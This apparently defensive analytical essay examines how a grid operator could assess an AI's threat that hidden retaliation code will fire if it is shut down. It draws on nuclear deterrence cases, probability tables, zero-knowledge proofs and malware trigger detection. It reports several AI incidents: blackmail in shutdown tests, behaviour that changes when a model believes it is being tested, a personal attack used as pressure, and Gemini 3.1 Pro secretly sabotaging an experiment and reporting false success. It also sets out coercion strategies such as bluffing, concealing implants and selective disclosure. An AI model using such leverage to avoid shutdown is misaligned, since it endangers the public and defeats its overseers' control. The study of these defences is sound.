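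A low score is less reassuring if the model recognised the test. When the original researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to judge whether its situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. Anthropic said it withheld full results on these scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was in a test, so the company didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). Published scenarios can also end up in training data, as *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes, which makes them easier to recognise.

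The operator could also misuse a good score. Suppose the staff learned that the AI almost never makes threats, and lowered b to 1% while keeping the prior at 10%. The formula would give a posterior of 92%, making the best-behaved model's threat the most believable. But a model unwilling to threaten people is probably also unwilling to plant a trigger, so the staff should lower the prior as well. With a prior of 0.1%, the posterior would be about 9%.

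Some newer models have caused harm without making a threat first. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. The paper also reports tests of 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where the model objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it reasoned that if it openly cancelled the job, the staff would notice and probably restart it, so it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success.

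## Why announce a trigger, and why hide one?

Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its sabotage because it expected staff to undo an open refusal. An AI with a retaliation trigger has a similar reason to keep quiet, since a defender who hears about the trigger can search for it, disconnect machines or rebuild them. But a trigger that nobody knows about can't persuade anyone to leave the AI running. Whether secrecy or persuasion matters more to the AI depends on what it wants the trigger for.

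### The Doomsday Machine

In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Soviet ambassador reveals that the machine exists only after a rogue American general has ordered such an attack. Dr. Strangelove, an adviser to the American president, objects that the machine is pointless if nobody knows about it, and the ambassador replies that the Soviet premier was going to announce it on Monday.

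In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) point to another problem in the same scene, where an American general, Buck Turgidson, dismisses the ambassador's news as a communist trick. The machine is real in the film, but a bluffing ambassador would have said the same thing at the same moment. The grid operator's staff have the same difficulty telling a real trigger from a bluff.

Deciding whether to announce a trigger is harder for an AI than it was for the fictional premier, because an announcement might make hidden code less effective. The Doomsday Machine would have worked just as well after one.

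### When states reveal secret weapons

Green and Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an opponent learns of them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost tracking ability.

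A state that hides such a capability gets no deterrence from it. If the state announces the capability without proof, the opponent may not believe it, and if it demonstrates the capability, the opponent may learn how to defeat it. Green and Long suggest that policymakers ask how unique the capability is and how easily the opponent could counter it.

Concealment makes sense for an irreplaceable capability that the opponent could easily counter. One example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command systems, known from East German intelligence sources. The weaknesses it exploited were probably fairly easy for the Soviets to fix, so the United States gave them no hint of the programme.

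A state loses less by revealing a capability if it has others like it and the opponent will be slow to respond. After the Soviets shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This interception capability was useful but hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

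Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, apply the same reasoning to long peacetime rivalries. They conclude that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and if it is unclear whether the opponent can respond. Most earlier scholars had thought states had little reason to reveal such capabilities.

David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to the article in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long about the danger of technology spreading. Code spreads more easily than submarine technology. For example, the design of Mini Shai-Hulud's trigger reappeared in other malicious packages. A defender who publishes a captured implant so that other companies can scan for it may also give criminals a model to copy.

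Holmes (2020), reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, adds a practical objection to extreme secrecy: a weapon its owner never practises with may perform badly or fail completely. The same applies to a hidden payload that an AI has never run on real grid equipment.

### Applying the two tests to hidden code

Hidden code is usually easy to counter, because engineers who find it can delete it, and a rebuild would remove it even if they didn't find it. By contrast, the Soviets could not have replaced their submarine fleet within weeks of learning that the Americans could track it.

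The operator may still respond slowly, because it can't take every control system offline at once and managers may resist spending $100 million on a threat they doubt. If the AI expects a rebuild to take months and needs only a few weeks, an announcement might be worth the risk.

Whether revealing one implant exposes the others depends on how much they have in common. If an AI has installed 20 identical implants, showing the operator one would give the operator's staff the traces to find the other 19. If all 20 are different, the AI could reveal one and keep most of its threat. An AI's refusal to reveal any is therefore consistent with either a bluff or a real set of identical implants.

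An AI that only wants to stay on also has less to gain than a state from hiding its weapon. A state can keep a weapon secret in a crisis and then use it to win the war. The AI gains nothing from a trigger that fires after it has been switched off, so the trigger is useful only as a threat made before the shutdown. The AI therefore has a stronger reason than most states to announce its weapon, unless the shutdown comes without warning.

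### Perimeter

The closest real counterpart to the Doomsday Machine is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes how it worked, largely from interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it. A senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one but still had a link to the General Staff, it shut down after somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour without further signs of attack. If the link was down, whoever was on duty in a protected bunker could launch command missiles, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving weapons.

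The Soviet Union did not announce the system. George Shultz, US secretary of state for most of the Reagan presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the Soviets' chief arms negotiator at the time, had not heard of it either.

In an interview that KPBS (2009) published, Thompson gave three reasons for the silence. The Soviet military was secretive about everything. It also feared that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system. Finally, according to Yarynich and another former official, Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves, and it could serve that purpose without the Americans knowing. By late 1983, new American missiles in Germany had cut the expected warning time to 10 or 15 minutes. Leaders who knew that retaliation was guaranteed could wait to see whether a radar alarm was real, rather than launch at once.

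The United States relied on aircraft that could order a launch if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. It kept them in the air around the clock and told the Soviets about them. Knowing about the aircraft would not have made them easy for the Soviets to destroy, so by Green and Long's second test the United States had less to lose by announcing them.

#### How outsiders learned of it

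On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) identified it as an exercise of the secret system, in which the first missile had relayed the launch order to the second. He relied on Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on US officials who confirmed important details. The Americans had tracked the launches but needed the designers' accounts to understand them.

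Official confirmation came much later. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty, according to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019). Ryabikhin adds that the system's characteristics are still unknown.

#### Could it launch without a human?

Soviet insiders contradict one another on whether an automatic trigger was ever put in place. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes notes from a December 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. He said a system was in place that needed nobody to push a button, although it would be switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later, Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger but the Soviet military had never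 put it into practice. According to Surikov, the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, published a Soviet document that supports Surikov. In 1985 a Communist Party official, Oleg Belyakov, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system had received too little attention. Belyakov wanted leaders to activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Like Dr. Strangelove, he had concluded that the Soviet Union would have to announce a system meant to deter the Americans.

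The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes another abandoned design, a dead man's switch that would have launched the command missiles unless someone sent a stop order in time. The planners dropped it because they might have been unable to stop the launch.

The dispute resurfaced in September 2026, when the *Sunday Times* and two partner organisations reported that Russia had revived the Dead Hand. They reviewed about 2.5 million documents and records, and calculated that a command post inside a mountain in the Urals had taken about 20,000 tonnes of steel. They cited a retired general, Victor Khalin, who wrote that the site could carry out an automatic retaliatory strike. Podvig (2026) replies in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that Russia never switched the system off and that an automatic mode was already possible in the 1980s.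 He also doubts that it matters much whether an officer sees a red light and turns the key or a wire carries the signal to the lock.

The steel and cable are good evidence of a large bunker, but they can't show the rule for sending a launch order from it. The grid operator could have the same problem if it found clear signs of an intrusion but no code, because it still wouldn't know what would trigger the damage.

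#### Medvedev's remark

On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, responded online to criticism from Donald Trump. TASS's *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of 'walking dead'* quotes him telling Trump to consider how dangerous a "dead hand" can be, "even one that doesn't exist in nature". He added a laughing emoji. Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025) reports that Trump ordered two nuclear submarines into position the next day, in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (Shelton, 2025) reports that the Kremlin then played the matter down.

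Medvedev hadn't said that Russia had an automatic system, and his wording left room to deny it. The remark added nothing to what outsiders knew about Perimeter, yet it contributed to a military response. A defender can likewise react to an alarming hint that contains no new evidence.

### Four cases for the defender

The previous section imagined 1,000 AIs in the same position, of which 100 had a working trigger. If half of those announce it and a fifth of the other 900 bluff, the AIs fall into four groups:

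| Case | AIs out of 1,000 | What the operator hears | Result of shutting the AI down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced and real | 50 | A threat | Damage, unless the operator has removed the code |
| Announced and false | 180 | The same threat | No damage |
| Concealed and real | 50 | Nothing | Damage without warning |
| No trigger, no announcement | 720 | Nothing | No damage |

A threat again raises the probability that an AI has a trigger from 10% to about 22%, but silence lowers it only to about 6.5%, because 50 of the 770 silent AIs have one.

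Even this small reassurance depends on AIs with triggers being more likely to claim to have one than AIs without them. If half of each group made the claim, 50 of the 500 silent AIs would have a trigger, so the chance that a silent AI had one would still be 10%. If only a tenth of the AIs with triggers announced them and a fifth of the others bluffed, that chance would rise to about 11%.

An AI that wants revenge has no reason to announce its trigger. The code will do the damage anyway, and a warning would only give engineers time to remove it. An AI that schedules an attack for months after its shutdown has the same reason to stay silent. Davis Lu apparently gave his employer no warning of the code that locked out his colleagues. An AI that does want to bargain might also say nothing until someone threatens to switch it off, so its silence before then is even weaker evidence that it has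 no trigger.

Asking other copies of the AI may not help either. Kvitsinsky could have sincerely told the Americans that he knew of no Soviet doomsday system. Similarly, a copy with no record of what another copy did could honestly but mistakenly deny that a trigger exists.

The four cases also apply to each possible trigger separately. An AI might bluff about one and conceal another, so disproving the announced trigger does not rule out an unannounced one. Even if the operator proves that no code is set to act if a signal stops for 48 hours, other code could still be set to act on a certain date.

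Whether disproving the AI's claim also rules out unannounced triggers depends on the method the operator used. Proof that the AI never had a route into the network would rule out any unannounced triggers there too, and a complete rebuild would remove them. But if the AI named one machine and engineers found nothing on it, they would have ruled out only a trigger on that machine. None of these methods would rule out a trigger on another company's network.

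A false announcement could also be a diversion. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* argues that revealing some weapons can lead rivals to waste resources, and cites the American B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as successes. An AI could use a bluff to keep investigators busy in one network while its code remained in another. Even if the operator thinks the threat to its own network is empty, it should therefore warn any other company whose network the AI could have reached.

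### Revealing the effect but not the place

An AI can try to get the benefits of both announcing and hiding a trigger by saying what its code will do but not where it is. Holmes recommends a similar approach for governments, which can show that they are able to strike ships at long range while hiding the missile's technical details.

According to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft technology worked, but misled them about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had developed a system to counter the technology.

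The Soviets could compare what the Americans revealed about stealth with other sources, because their intelligence services were already collecting information on it. The grid operator has only the AI's description of the damage, and even a detailed description should add little to the staff's confidence, because an AI that was bluffing could have written it.

Withholding the trigger's location doesn't show that the AI is lying either, since a truthful AI would want to protect the code. Governments have exploited this kind of uncertainty too, as Iraq did over its weapons programmes.

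Hiding the code's location protects it less if the AI has named the network, because the operator can rebuild everything in it. The AI could avoid this by saying only that the code is somewhere in "outside networks", but then no single company would have much reason to press for the AI to stay on. If the claim had a 10% chance of being true and 500 companies were equally likely to be the one affected, each would face a 0.02% chance. The developer or a government, though, would have to consider the risk to all 500 together.

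The stealth campaign also shows that someone with a real capability may lie about the details. If the AI named 20 machines and all were clean, it might have been bluffing, or it might have named the wrong 20 to protect the compromised ones. The staff should check the named machines first, because that takes little effort, but a clean result there wouldn't clear the other 19,980.

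## What evidence could show a defender that the trigger is real?

A bluffing AI can write as detailed a message as a truthful one, so the grid operator needs evidence that its staff can inspect, such as a stolen file, a damaged machine or a piece of code. For the threat to be real, the AI must have gained access and installed the trigger, and the trigger must still be in place, respond to the stated condition and deliver a working payload. Most evidence is relevant to only one or two of these requirements.

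### Inside knowledge and stolen data

On the morning of 29 January 1979, the general manager of a General Electric uranium plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, found a letter and a sample of uranium oxide powder at his office door. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979), the writer said he had taken two five-gallon containers of the powder, and gave their serial numbers and weight. He demanded $100,000 by Thursday, or he would send samples to newspaper editors, senators and anti-nuclear groups. The commission's *IE Investigation Report No. 70-1113/79-04* (1979) adds that if he still had not been paid after that, he would scatter the powder from one container through a large American city, and that the second container was for another city.

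The serial numbers alone were weak evidence, since anyone working near the containers could have copied them. The manager confirmed that the numbers were genuine and that the containers were missing from their assigned places. The FBI then received a rapid opinion from Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory's *One Hour Technical and Operational Assessment* (1979) judged the threat probably real because of the missing containers and the sample. It also noted that the writer hadn't described any way of scattering the powder. On 1 February the FBI arrested a contractor's temporary employee and recovered all the material.

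An AI could offer a network diagram, a password or a page from an internal report as its equivalent of the uranium sample. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the operator can't confirm the theft by checking whether anything is missing. The nearest substitute is a log of who read the file and when. Without a matching log entry, the AI may have got the file from an old leak, a supplier or another intruder.

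The age of the data also matters, because a three-year-old diagram shows that someone had access three years ago, while a control-room log from this morning shows access today. A working password shows that the AI could get in now, but not that it ever has.

None of this shows that the AI left any code behind. With proof of access alone, the chance of a working trigger would still be only 16%.

### A small demonstration

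Suppose the AI announces that one control system will fail at noon, and at noon something wipes it. The operator now knows that the AI can damage at least one machine. But the AI may have sent the command over a live connection. In that case, there might be no dormant code anywhere, and switching the AI off would end the danger. Engineers should therefore check whether the machine received any network traffic just before it failed.

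Even if dormant code did the damage, it may have run on a timer. In that case, the demonstration would not show whether other copies are set to run when a signal stops.

States have a similar difficulty in showing what their hackers can do. Libicki (2013) writes in the RAND report *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* that these capabilities "resist such demonstration". An attacker can break into a system and leave evidence of having been there, but, as the technology writer Chandler Harris summarises the report, getting into a system is not the same as making it fail.

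Libicki (2018) adds in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* that an attacker with impressive general abilities may be unable to harm a particular target, and can't be sure whether it can until it gets inside. So a wiped office computer is poor evidence that the AI can wipe control equipment, which runs different software.

Libicki also points out that neither side may know how long the victim would take to recover, and the harm is roughly proportional to that time. A demonstration lets the operator measure recovery time on one machine. If staff restore the wiped machine from a backup in three hours, they may conclude that the $2 billion estimate of the damage was too high. But they should allow for the extra difficulty of restoring 20 machines at once, perhaps during a blackout.

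Uncertainty about the effects can also encourage wishful thinking. Libicki argues that leaders inclined to take risks can tell themselves that a cyberattack won't work or won't hurt much, which is harder to believe about an air raid. A manager who doesn't want to spend $100 million on a rebuild has a similar temptation.

### Disclosing one implant

The AI could instead tell the operator where one implant is. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) recommends a version of this to governments. Threatening a specific cyberattack helps the victim prevent it, so the paper suggests that a state privately reveal one weakness in the victim's systems, or even a logic bomb already in place, and rely on its remaining weapons.

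They argue that once a state reveals one weapon, the victim can be reasonably sure that the remaining weapons are at least as damaging. Giving up a weapon that took months to prepare also shows resolve, and the choice of weapon shows how much the state cares about the dispute. Exposing a logic bomb in a region's power supply sends a stronger message than exposing a way to block a database.

The grid operator's engineers could test an implant the AI discloses on an isolated copy of a control system. They should also look for it in backups made before the AI's message. If the backups don't contain it, the AI may have installed it only to have something to disclose.

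Once engineers have removed the implant, however, that machine is no longer in danger. The remaining threat depends on the other 19 implants, and the disclosed one is only indirect evidence that they exist. Neuman and Poznansky assume a state with a range of cyber weapons, but the operator doesn't know whether the AI has such a range. Disclosing one implant gives up a twentieth of the AI's leverage if it has 20, and all its real leverage if it has only one. In the second case, the AI may still gain overall if the operator believes the other 19 exist.

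The argument about resolve is also weaker for an AI. Neuman and Poznansky had in mind projects such as Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, which required several organisations and detailed intelligence about the equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) expects AI to ease the shortage of experts, which has been the main limit on such operations. Anthropic reports that developers have patched 629 of the software flaws it has disclosed to them, and that its models have found more flaws than its human reviewers have had time to process. An AI that finds flaws at this rate may lose very little by giving one up.

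Even if the AI has many flaws to exploit, it doesn't necessarily have many implants. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that cheaper bug finding doesn't directly make attackers more capable, because they can often get in more cheaply with stolen passwords, known flaws or an insider's help. Once in, the AI would still have to install code that works on the operator's control systems. But the second copy of an implant may take far less work than the first, so if the AI gives up one of 20 copies, the defender learns little about how much work went into them.

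Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge that revealing one weapon may expose others that enter systems the same way, although they expect this to matter less when each tool is made for a specific target. They also acknowledge that the victim may misread the disclosure. A grid operator could mistake the AI's implant for the work of an ordinary criminal, or take the disclosure as a sign that the AI has decided to cooperate.

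Finally, they doubt that cyber threats can win large concessions, noting that the United States wouldn't give up Hawaii to prevent a blackout, but they think such threats might work for smaller demands. A grid operator could see leaving an AI switched on for another month as a small demand, even if the AI's developer considers it a dangerous one.

### Checking a sample

An operator who knows of one implant might ask the AI to disclose more. If the AI claims 20 and lists all the machines, the staff can check every one. If it will reveal only a few, that sample is still useful, but it is much stronger evidence when the operator chooses which ones, because an AI with only three implants could otherwise disclose those three and claim 17 more.

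Suppose the AI has a numbered list of 20 machines, and the operator picks three numbers at random. If only 10 of the machines really hold an implant, the chance that all three checks succeed is

10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 10.5%

The fractions shrink because each successful check leaves one fewer real implant among the remaining machines. With other numbers of real implants, the chances are:

| Machines on the list that hold an implant | Chance that all three checks succeed |
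|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 19 | 85% |
| 15 | 39.9% |
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% |

If the staff had thought the number was either 10 or 20, with equal probability, three successes would raise the probability of 20 to about 90%, and a fourth to about 96%.

The calculation assumes that the AI can't change the list after hearing the operator's choice. If it can, an AI with only three implants can pass by assigning the chosen numbers to those three. The calculation also assumes that the AI can't install new implants during the test, so the staff should again look for each implant in older backups.

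One failed check wouldn't disprove the whole claim. If routine maintenance had removed one of 20 real implants without the AI noticing, three random checks would include that machine 15% of the time. In that case, the staff would find an error in the list even though the other 19 implants were still in place.

The first successful check may matter more to the shutdown decision than whether 10 or 20 are real. If 10 were real and the operator removed three, seven would remain, and wiping a few control systems might be enough to cause a blackout. Further checks are useful mainly because they help engineers find the rest.

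Comparing several implants also shows how much the copies vary. Engineers can trust a clean scan more if all three are identical.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof appears to offer the AI a way to convince the operator. It is a cryptographic procedure that lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The prover can show that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but the verifier doesn't learn whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

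*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) lists the properties such a proof needs. The verifier must accept true statements (completeness), have only a negligible chance of accepting false ones (soundness), and learn nothing about the secret (zero knowledge).

#### Proving knowledge of a software flaw

Security researchers want such proofs because publishing the details of a flaw helps attackers, but a company that receives a private report may ignore it. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes early results from the US defence research agency's SIEVE programme. A team at the security company Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock through a flaw in the lock's processor, without revealing the flaw or how to use it.

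Another SIEVE team, led by the company Galois, developed Cheesecloth, a tool for larger programs (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023). Both sides have the program, but the prover also has a secret input, such as a malformed image file, that makes the program misbehave. Cheesecloth turns the program's execution into a very large set of logical conditions, which the prover can satisfy only with an input that sets off the flaw. The prover and verifier then exchange messages until the verifier is convinced. The verifier learns the type of flaw and an upper limit on how many steps the program takes to reach it.

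Cuéllar and colleagues tested the tool on flaws that were already public:

| Program | Flaw | Steps | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | Writes outside its assigned memory | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | Writes outside its assigned memory | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | Leaks other users' data (the "Heartbleed" flaw) | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

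The method has since become faster. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that the GRIT proof took 17 minutes in October 2020 and 1 minute 33 seconds in March 2024.

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a new result. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported that they had found a way for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. They proved that they had a circuit, a sequence of quantum operations, that was below a stated size and correctly performed the most resource-intensive step of the attack on most inputs. They did not reveal the circuit. They say earlier work on such proofs had used only already reported flaws.

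#### Forged proofs

Two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's. Its circuit supposedly used none of the most demanding operations, but it really used about six million. Trail of Bits had exploited mistakes in the program Google used to check circuits, so Google's original verification software accepted the proof. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claims stand. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and proof software instead of scientific experts.

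Researchers keep finding weaknesses in that software. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws, since patched, in widely used systems for proving that a program ran correctly. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) shows that an error in a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can lead to a valid proof about a computation the programmer never wrote. The paper also cites a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost the payment system Payy about $1.9 million. Payy's own code was correct, but the proof system underneath it had a bug.

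An AI that can find the flaws needed to break into a grid might also find one in the proof software, so the operator's experts would have to examine that software before relying on a proof the AI supplies.

#### The gap between a program and a machine

Even a perfect proof of this kind wouldn't show that the trigger exists. The smart lock proof would show a homeowner that someone knows how to open that model of lock, but not that anyone had entered the house or left something inside. Similarly, an AI could prove that it knows of a flaw in software the operator uses. This would make access more plausible, but the operator may have blocked that route in other ways, and the AI may never have tried it.

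*Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes between showing a flaw in an isolated test and showing that an attack works from start to finish against a deployed system. A flaw shown only in isolation may be harmless in practice, because reaching it requires special permissions or other defences stop the attack. But even a successful attack on a realistic copy of the grid wouldn't show that the AI had carried it out on the real one.

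Public blockchains are an exception because everyone can see their programs and current balances. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that someone can therefore prove that, starting from the publicly recorded state, a secret sequence of transactions would drain an account. Anyone can check that the starting state in the proof matches the real one.

No such public record exists for a machine in an electricity substation. The AI could run a program on data that it says came from the machine's disk, and give a mathematical proof that the program found an implant there. The proof would guarantee that the program ran correctly on that data, but the AI could have invented the data, so someone has to inspect the machine to find out.

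### How proof goes stale

Evidence about a computer describes it at a particular time. An implant that engineers recover on Monday shows what was on one machine that day. By Friday, staff may have unknowingly removed implants from other machines when they reinstalled those machines. Some code also shuts itself down after a set time, as the Mini Shai-Hulud monitoring service did after 24 hours.

Suppose each machine has a 2% chance of being reinstalled during routine maintenance in any week, and that reinstalling it removes any implant. After six months, about 12 of 20 implants would be left on average, so the AI's number would be badly out of date. But the chance that all 20 had gone would be less than one in a million. A defender can therefore still tell from old evidence that some danger remains, but not how much.

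Evidence can also become outdated because the AI, while it still has access, can add implants, move them or change their trigger conditions. The staff should therefore repeat important checks after cutting it off. If they fear that cutting off access would also stop the signal, they have to do as many checks as they can beforehand and treat the results as provisional.

### Why convincing evidence helps with removal

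To be sure that an implant exists, the operator has to find and examine it. The operator can then remove it and search for similar code elsewhere. Wilmington was simpler because recovering two containers ended the threat, whereas code can be copied any number of times.

Weaker evidence can also help. Investigators may be able to trace a stolen file to the account that read it, and a proof about a flaw in a particular program shows the operator which program to isolate or inspect. Fixing the flaw would prevent further break-ins through it, but it wouldn't remove code the AI had already installed.

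Google's experience suggests that even a well-designed proof helps others work out what it keeps secret. About two months after the announcement, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits that needed similar computing resources. Gidney (2026), one of the Google researchers, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that Schrottenloher had worked out the main ideas from the team's earlier papers. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. He explains that such an announcement draws attention to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can make it easier to find.

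The operator therefore has good reason to ask where an implant is, but not to ask for a demonstration. A demonstration does real damage, and it may also erase the code responsible by wiping the machine. The staff would then be more worried and still have nothing to scan for, unless they had kept logs or a recent backup elsewhere.

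## Can analysis of a program show that it hides a trigger?

Once the grid operator's engineers have a suspicious program, perhaps from a backup or from a machine the AI named, they can run it and watch what it does, or examine its code. Running it is quicker, but a hidden trigger will often stay dormant throughout the test.

### Why running a program proves little

Automated malware analysis systems typically run an unknown program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and record what it does (Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs*). The recording covers only the parts of the program that ran. The Michelangelo virus, for example, delivered its payload only on 6 March, so a test on a randomly chosen day had about a 1 in 365 chance of revealing it.

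A narrower condition is even easier to miss. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a worm that attacks only at 10:06 on 9 November. A test in a random minute of the year would have about a 1 in 526,000 chance of catching it. Other malware stays inactive if it detects that it is in a sandbox.

The operator can at least test the condition the AI stated. If the operator's engineers withhold the signal from an isolated copy of a control system and nothing happens, the program may be harmless, but the AI may also have misstated the condition, or the copy may lack something the code checks for.

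### Working out the condition from the code

In 2007, analysts mostly looked for triggers by hand. They ran the malware, saw nothing, studied some of the code, guessed which input to change and tried again, until they found the trigger or ran out of time or patience. Brumley and colleagues, who describe this routine, built a tool called MineSweeper to automate it.

The engineers first choose which inputs might matter, such as the clock, the keyboard or the network. MineSweeper then runs the program with those inputs replaced by unknowns, like the *x* in an equation. When the program reaches a comparison that depends on an unknown, such as whether the day is the 9th, MineSweeper explores both outcomes and records what each one requires. This technique is known as symbolic execution. In the example worm, reaching the attack requires

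day = 9, month = 11, hour = 10 and minute = 6

A separate piece of software, the solver, looks for an input that meets all the requirements on a route, or shows that none exists. If it finds one, MineSweeper runs the program again with that input so that the engineers can watch the hidden code run. The tool gives the program a false time, so they don't have to wait for November.

Brumley and colleagues tried it on four real programs:

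| Program | Trigger | Comparisons that depended on the trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | Date | 11 | 28 min |
| NetSky, an email worm | Date and hour | 6 | 9 min |
| Perfect Keylogger, which records typing | Title of the open window | 2 | 2 min |
| TFN, a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Commands sent over the network | 14 | 21 min |

MineSweeper found that NetSky would attack on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 a.m. For MyDoom, it found two attack dates and the date the worm would stop spreading. The grid operator needs this kind of detail, because code that fires after 48 hours of silence might also fire on a fixed date, or might have expired already.

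The researchers already knew about the triggers in both worms, and four programs are far too few to establish a detection probability. MineSweeper also made very slow progress on Perfect Keylogger until the researchers gave it a summary of a standard function for comparing text. It can miss a trigger if the engineers haven't selected the right type of input or the solver runs out of time.

A program can also check for a trigger value without containing it. It stores a hash, a scrambled version of the value that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and compares it with the hash of each input. The solver can't find the trigger value from the hash. But the engineers can skip the check and make the program run the hidden branch, which shows what the code would do but not when it would run.

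### Detectors and false alarms

*TriggerScope* (2016) describes a tool that flags suspicious Android apps by reading their code without running it. The tool looks for conditions that involve the time, the phone's location or an incoming text message, then checks whether they control a sensitive operation. Its developers tested it on 9,582 harmless apps and a set of malware with triggers, and reported a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%.

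The developers couldn't share the tool, so Samhi and Bartel built their own version for *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (2021) and ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analyzing about 80% of them, taking 21 seconds per app on average, and flagged 99,651. Samhi and Bartel put the false-alarm rate at more than 17%. About 98% of the flagged conditions involved the time, which many ordinary apps also check.

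Samhi and Bartel could lower the rate to about 0.3% only by making drastic changes, such as removing 90% of the operations that the tool treated as sensitive. They warn that a tool with these settings might miss many real logic bombs.

Suppose the operator's engineers think there is a 10% chance that a program they have recovered hides a trigger. If a tool catches every trigger but also flags 17% of harmless programs, a flag raises the probability to about 40%. A stricter version might flag only 0.3% of harmless programs but catch just 30% of triggers. Its flag would raise the probability to about 92%, but a clean result would lower it only from 10% to about 7%.

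*Difuzer* (2021) aims to find triggers without relying on a fixed list of types, as TriggerScope does. It traces how data reaches the conditions that control sensitive operations, then looks for conditions that are unusual compared with those in other apps. But a condition like the AI's might not look unusual in a substation. Industrial equipment often has a watchdog timer, which restarts a device or puts it in a safe state if an expected signal stops. A dead man's switch uses the same condition, so engineers have to look at what the code does when the signal stops.

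### What no method can do

No tool can find every trigger without ever raising a false alarm. The most general result showing this is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

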